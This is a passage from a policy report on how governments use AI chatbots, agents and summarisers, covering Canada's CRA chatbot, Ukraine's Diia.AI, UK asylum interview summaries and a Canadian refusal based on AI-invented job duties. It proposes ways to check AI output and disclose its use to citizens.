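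The auditors also asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions. It got two right, while publicly available AI tools got five right. Six questions are too few to rank the tools, and Charlie picked its answers from fixed scripts. The agency has since replaced Charlie with a generative AI chatbot, according to CKOM. According to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025), the new chatbot was about 90 per cent accurate in tests before release, but the agency could not confirm its accuracy in live use.

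Under the threshold rule, if staff get half of general tax questions wrong, an AI that is 40 per cent likely to be wrong should keep the question, or preferably admit that it could not confirm the answer and link to the relevant tax rule. The same AI should hand over a question about someone's own tax account, where staff are wrong 7 per cent of the time, unless the handover is very expensive.

Staff are a safe fallback when a citizen needs someone to open a file, change a claim, use discretion or send a police car, because making a chatbot more accurate does not enable it to do those things. For questions about published rules, staff are a poor fallback unless they have better sources or more time than the system does. The Canadian agency gave its staff little reason to take that time. Accuracy and completeness made up 9 per cent of a staff member's performance score, while call length and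 keeping to the schedule made up 45 per cent.

An agency can fix this more easily than it can fix a language model. It can reward staff for correct answers, give them the same search tool that its chatbot uses, and have the same reviewers mark answers from both. It should also contact people it has misinformed. The Canadian auditors found that even after an evaluator had identified a wrong answer, nobody contacted the caller to correct it.

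## Field evidence on AI that handles applications and case files

A citizen who got a wrong answer in a chat can reread the conversation. But if an agent filed the wrong form for her, or a caseworker relied on a faulty summary of her file, she may have only a letter stating the result.

### What Diia.AI does with a typed request

Ukraine's Diia.AI opened on the government's Diia portal on 1 September 2025 with a single service, an income certificate (Kyrychenko, *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal*, 2025). The user signs in and types what she wants (UNN, *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*), and the certificate arrives in her account with an email notification (OECD, *Diia AI Assistant*, 2025). Glavnoe's *Ukraine launches Diia.AI* reports that more than 350,000 people had tried the service by the time of a ministry summit in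 2026.

*Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, announced three more services in the phone app: residency certificates for adults, residency certificates for children, and notices of new traffic fines with a payment link. The announcement doesn't mention a screen for checking the details first or a way to cancel a certificate. This probably matters little for certificates, because they repeat what the state already has on record and someone who gets the wrong one can ignore it.

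The fine is different because the agent only supplies the payment link. The citizen makes the payment herself, but she may not be able to reverse it. Before she pays, she needs to know whether payment counts as accepting the fine and how long she has to object. A message that includes a payment link but doesn't mention objections makes paying much easier than contesting.

### Permission before a step, and a way back after it

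The United Arab Emirates plans to use agents in half of its government sectors, services and operations by 2028. Its Arabic-language design guide covers assistants that work out the necessary steps, "complete permitted actions" and follow up, with human support when needed, according to the English summary from the UAE Government (2026). The summary doesn't specify who gives permission or whether an applicant could withdraw it. For example, a department could give its agent general permission to submit housing applications without asking each applicant.

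The most detailed designs are mock-ups. *Designing for delegation*, by the digital government company Ad Hoc, describes a hypothetical agent that is renewing a business licence when it discovers that the owner has moved. The owner has chosen in advance whether the agent should stop, update the address after checking with her, or update it and carry on. In another screen, the agent works overnight, changing the address at 2:12, paying a $75 fee at 2:18, checking the owner's tax status at 2:25 and submitting the application at 2:34. She later sees a list of these actions with buttons to pause, revert or contact a person.

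A list like this is a good record, but it comes after the fee has been paid. The design offers "revert" only for some actions, so the owner should learn which ones before she delegates the job. A third mock-up, for unemployment benefits, shows 87 per cent confidence overall but only 45 per cent for coordinating a claim across several states, and someone who has worked in two states needs to see the lower figure.

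An agent should not ask about everything, though. Suppose a confirmation costs the citizen 50p worth of time, the agent is wrong 3 per cent of the time, and she notices half of its errors. Asking is then worthwhile if an error would cost more than about £33 (0.50 ÷ 0.015). If constant prompts have worn her down so that she notices only one error in ten, the figure rises to £167. When a step can be undone, the loss is only the cost of undoing it plus any harm in the meantime, so the agent can more often go ahead. A declaration to a benefits department is well above either figure. If an agent were about to report Leanne's job, it could write:

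> I am ready to report that you start work on 3 May and will earn £600 a month. This counts as an official report and will change your payment. I cannot withdraw it once it is sent, but you can send a correction. Are the start date and earnings right?

### What a model missed in child welfare files

Citizens don't see the other uses of AI. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, researchers and staff at a large Canadian child welfare agency studied the files of 720 families whose cases had closed by June 2025. The agency wanted to know why some cases stayed open so long. Each family normally has a plan of activities, such as working with a mediator on custody. Caseworkers had also written 52,748 notes on visits, calls and emails.

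The team gave Llama 3.1, a small open model, one note and one activity at a time. The model summarised the note, then assessed from that summary whether the family was making progress on the activity. One researcher read and hand-labelled all 6,031 notes from 100 of the cases, consulting two colleagues at the agency about unclear ones. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

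| Length of case | Kappa | Unrelated notes marked as progress | Related notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model did worst on the longer cases, where it reported progress too often. When a plan called for a stronger "support system", it counted notes that mentioned any kind of support. It also missed relevant notes because it could not connect a hospital's initials with the mental health treatment in the plan. These errors come from a small, dated model working on files without names, and a current model would probably make fewer of them.

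Even with a better model, people would still disagree over what counts as progress. In one family, the parents were supposed to see a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. A manager might not count this as progress, since mediation is not the caseworker's job. But it might count, because caseworkers often help in such ways to build a relationship with a family. The agency's staff settled questions like this by discussion. A family that saw only "no progress recorded" would not learn that someone could have argued the opposite.

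Another weakness of the two-step method, and of any tool that summarises first, is that a fact left out of the summary is also missing from every judgement that relies on the summary.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports two pilot phases in 2024. Caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group, a reduction of 32 per cent. Specialists read every summary before caseworkers received it and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. About six of the 26 users who answered a survey (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries.

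In a sample of decisions, quality was similar with and without the tool. This is mildly reassuring about good summaries, but the specialists had already removed the bad ones they found. The pilot therefore couldn't show how caseworkers handle bad summaries, which is what an applicant would most want to know.

The tool went live for caseworkers on 27 April 2026 without that filter. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the results of later spot checks, which the digital rights group obtained. Home Office experts examined 203 summaries between April and July, and 22 per cent failed. At a second stage, 30 of the 56 summaries examined failed, or 54 per cent. Open Rights Group reports this as 15 per cent, apparently by dividing the 30 by all 203. Which figure is more informative depends on how the experts chose the 56, which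 is unclear.

If the 203 cases were a random sample, the 22 per cent has a margin of error of about six points either way. Critics stress that the sample was only about 0.3 per cent of cases, but precision depends on the number checked, not the share. It is less clear what "fail" means, and the experts may have been stricter than the pilot's specialists, so the figures do not establish that the tool got worse.

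According to the campaigners, the tool uses GPT-4o, which is old by now, and a newer model might do better. Decisions were also unreliable before the tool. Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* records that only 52 per cent met the Home Office's own standards in 2024. This makes it less realistic to compare the tool with a careful official who reads everything, but also less safe to assume that such an official will catch its mistakes.

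### Whether staff read the original

Ministers rely on that assumption. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the AI's output against the source. Both can be true, because a caseworker might read the transcript, then write the decision days later with the summary open, without ever comparing the two.

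The summaries saved 23 minutes per transcript, or 32 per cent, which implies that review time fell from about 72 minutes to 49. Some of that reduction may be harmless, since users described the summary as a refresher. But the pilot's summaries did not point to places in the transcript, so staff who wanted to check a sentence had to search for its source. The designers left references out to keep the pilot simple. References would be the most useful addition, for both staff and applicants.

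None of the caseworkers interviewed in the pilot felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. But people are poor judges of what influences their decisions, and the SNAP caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

A Canadian case shows that an assurance of human review can be unreliable. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that the immigration department refused an application from Dr Adé, a biomedical researcher, partly because of job duties she had never performed or described. The refusal letter disclosed the use of generative AI. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes a Toronto Star report that the letter also said an officer had verified all generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision. Her lawyer concluded that the software had "hallucinated my client's job description". It is hard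 to see how an officer who compared the duties with her application could have missed the error.

An agency could measure how often caseworkers catch faulty summaries by giving them practice files in which some summaries contain a planted error, such as a wrong date or a missing threat. If 22 per cent of summaries are faulty and staff catch nine in ten of those, about 2 per cent of decisions still rest on a faulty summary; if they catch half, 11 per cent do. The Home Office has not published a catch rate of this kind.

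### Whether to tell the citizen

Asylum applicants still do not learn that AI summarised their case, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The strongest reason to tell them is that only they know what they meant. Suppose an applicant told the interviewer that two men came to her house and that her brother later said they were police. A summary might shorten this to "police came to her home". If she writes elsewhere that she never knew who the men were, a caseworker could take this for a contradiction and doubt her whole account. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) points out that applicants can correct the interview record but never see the summary. Johari (2026) argues that a generative model reconstructs testimony instead of just retrieving it.

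Three barristers concluded in March 2026 that the Home Office's failure to tell asylum applicants about its use of AI is probably unlawful, according to Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*. They argued in part that people have a right to correct inaccurate personal data, which they can't use on a document they don't know exists. The group that commissioned the opinion campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, and the opinion does not bind a court.

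The case against disclosure starts from the official's responsibility for the decision. The Home Office says that trained caseworkers decide asylum claims and that its AI tools only help them navigate interview records and policy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). On this view, an applicant should challenge the official's reasons, whatever software the official used. EU law takes a similar approach to chat replies that staff have properly reviewed. A Canadian court also took this approach in *Haghshenas*, where a man blamed a program called Chinook for the refusal of his work permit. International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that the judge found a visa officer had made the decision. But Canada's immigration department says Chinook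 contains no AI, so the case is weak authority on AI-written summaries.

The other objection is that notices lose their meaning when they appear all the time. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office uses its AI tools in every asylum decision, so every letter would carry the same notice, which would have the same weakness as a blanket warning.

Both objections have some force against a bare statement that staff used AI. Dr Adé would have seen that something was wrong even without the disclaimer, because the letter set out the duties. Her lawyer mainly used the disclaimer to work out where to look for the cause. Responsibility is a good enough answer when the letter shows everything the official relied on, but not when the summary left something out, because the person writing a refusal letter cannot include a fact they never saw.

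A sensible rule would therefore depend on what the AI did. If it selected or restated the facts of a case, the agency should tell the citizen and give them the text it produced. If it only tidied the wording of an official's letter, an entry in a public register is enough. The UK's register lists GOV.UK Chat but not the asylum tools.

Ideally the applicant would see the summary before the decision, when they could correct an error with a phone call instead of an appeal. This would take time, and many applicants would need a translation. Some would dispute harmless wording. An agency that finds this too slow for every case could start with the claims it is inclined to refuse.

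### What to put in a decision letter

Official letters were failing to explain the calculations behind them long before language models. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which a royal commission reported on in 2023, software took people's yearly income from tax records and averaged it across the year's fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits, and so to owe money. The letters did not clearly explain the averaging, so people could not easily see what to dispute.

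Robodebt applied a fixed formula, so an auditor who found the flaw could recalculate every case. A language model may summarise one file correctly and add a false detail to the next. Each person therefore needs to see the facts used in their case as well as the published method.

Suppose the benefits department decides that Leanne has to repay four months of overpayments, and a caseworker used AI to go through her file. The letter could include this:

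> We used an AI system to summarise your messages and payslips. It did not make this decision. The summary is on page 3. We used these facts from it: you started work on 3 May, you earn £600 a month, you told us on 6 September, and you have one child. Priya Nair, who made the decision, compared each fact with your messages and payslips on 14 September. Page 2 shows how we worked out the amount for each month. If a fact is wrong or missing, you can tell us which one by phone or online. We will pause repayments while we check. You can still appeal.

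Someone can test the claim "Compared each fact with your messages and payslips", unlike "Verified by an officer", and the Canadian letter shows how little assurance that second phrase gives. The department should print the more specific wording only when it has a record that the official opened the documents and checked each fact. If she approved the summary without doing so, the letter should leave that wording out, and a manager should ask why she didn't check.

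The same goes for sources outside the file. The UK refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child based on a supposed official note that they could safely return, but a senior judge found that the note had probably never existed, as Betty de G. (2026) reported in *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme*. The article does not establish that AI was the cause. But when a decision cites a named document rather than "country information", a lawyer can ask to see it.

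Omissions are the hardest errors for citizens to find. A short list of facts makes them easier to spot than a long summary does. Leanne, for example, can see at once that the list leaves out the health condition she reported in June. When she points this out, the department has to correct the summary in her file as well as the decision, or the next caseworker will start from the same mistake.
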